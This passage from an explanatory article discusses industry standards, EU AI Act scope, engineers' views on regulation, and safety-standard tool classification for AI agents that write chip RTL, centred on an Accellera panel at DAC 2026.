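Accellera, the industry body responsible for several chip design and verification standards, held a panel on AI at the Design Automation Conference in July 2026. Accellera's *Community Newsletter* (2026) reports that nearly 100 people attended. The panellists were Jiang Hu of Texas A&M University, David Zhi LuoZhang of the start-up Bronco AI, and Simon Davidmann, a researcher on AI in chip design. They discussed how to exchange data between tools, protect privacy, compare AI systems and reproduce their results.

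The audience answered a live survey about how they use AI, where it helps most, where Accellera's standards could have the most impact, and what worries them. The newsletter gives no figures but reports two themes in the answers: the need for standards to connect AI with existing tools, and the problem of trust. Even with figures, a self-selected audience of this size would be a poor guide to the whole industry.

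Standards could cover data formats, Python programming interfaces and ways to exchange knowledge. Common interfaces would make agents easier to connect but would not show whether an agent had read the specification correctly. A shared format for provenance records would be more useful to a buyer who wants to know how a supplier produced a block.

In August, Accellera's chair, Lu Dai, was still inviting members to suggest where standards could help. None of the drafts the newsletter lists as close to release or public review is a standard for AI-written code. The closest is the Functional Safety Language, a common format for safety data. It will first cover the analysis of how parts fail and whether the system detects those failures. Accellera expects it to support AI-assisted work later.

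### Does the law reach design tools?

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on AI systems that serve as safety components of regulated products or are used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring and law enforcement. Chip design is not on that list. An agent that writes RTL is used during design, so it is not a component of the car in the ordinary sense, even if the brakes use a chip built from its code. On this reading, the Act does not make the agent a high-risk system, though a company with a safety-critical product should get legal advice before relying on that interpretation. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models fall mainly on the model's supplier.

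Engineers disagree about whether governments should go further. Semiconductor Engineering asked several of them, mostly about AI in general rather than design tools. Dana Neustadter of Synopsys argues that companies treat compliance as essential once a mandate brings liability. She also sees gaps in existing mandates, including the AI Act, and wants continuous monitoring, incident reports and clear thresholds for acceptable performance.

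Sylvain Guilley of Secure-IC favours a mandate agreed across the industry, because buyers and vendors otherwise lack shared definitions for their contracts. Design software vendors use different autonomy levels, which supports his point.

Alexander Petr of Keysight expects regulation to take too long, be open to wide interpretation and possibly slow the industry down. He says standards are outdated by the time they exist. John Weil of Synaptics doubts that governments have the technical knowledge, and expects the first rules to come from the car industry. He thinks they will apply to finished products and then affect how companies develop chips.

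Petr's objection is strong against rules about particular models or methods, but weaker against rules about evidence. DO-254 dates from 2000, yet its question about independent assessment applies unchanged to an AI agent. A mandate requiring companies to show how they would detect a tool's errors could last much longer than one listing approved models. It would still need the shared definitions that Guilley wants, especially of "independent".

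### Chips with no safety role

A company that makes a chip for a toy or a music player doesn't have to follow ISO 26262, DO-254 or IEC 61508 unless a customer's contract requires it. Its obligations come mainly from contracts, licences, confidentiality agreements and general law on defective products. These obligations mostly concern the finished chip or other companies' property, and rarely how an engineer produced the RTL. Open hardware projects can set rules for their own contributors, but not for companies that use their tools.

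Such a company can still borrow the classification in ISO 26262 without the paperwork. If it finds that an agent's work on the FIFO would rate TCL3, it knows that it has no reliable way to catch a misreading before the chip is manufactured. If a carmaker wants the same FIFO in two years, the company will also have to show how it checked the agent's code, and producing records from the original project will be much easier than verifying the block again.
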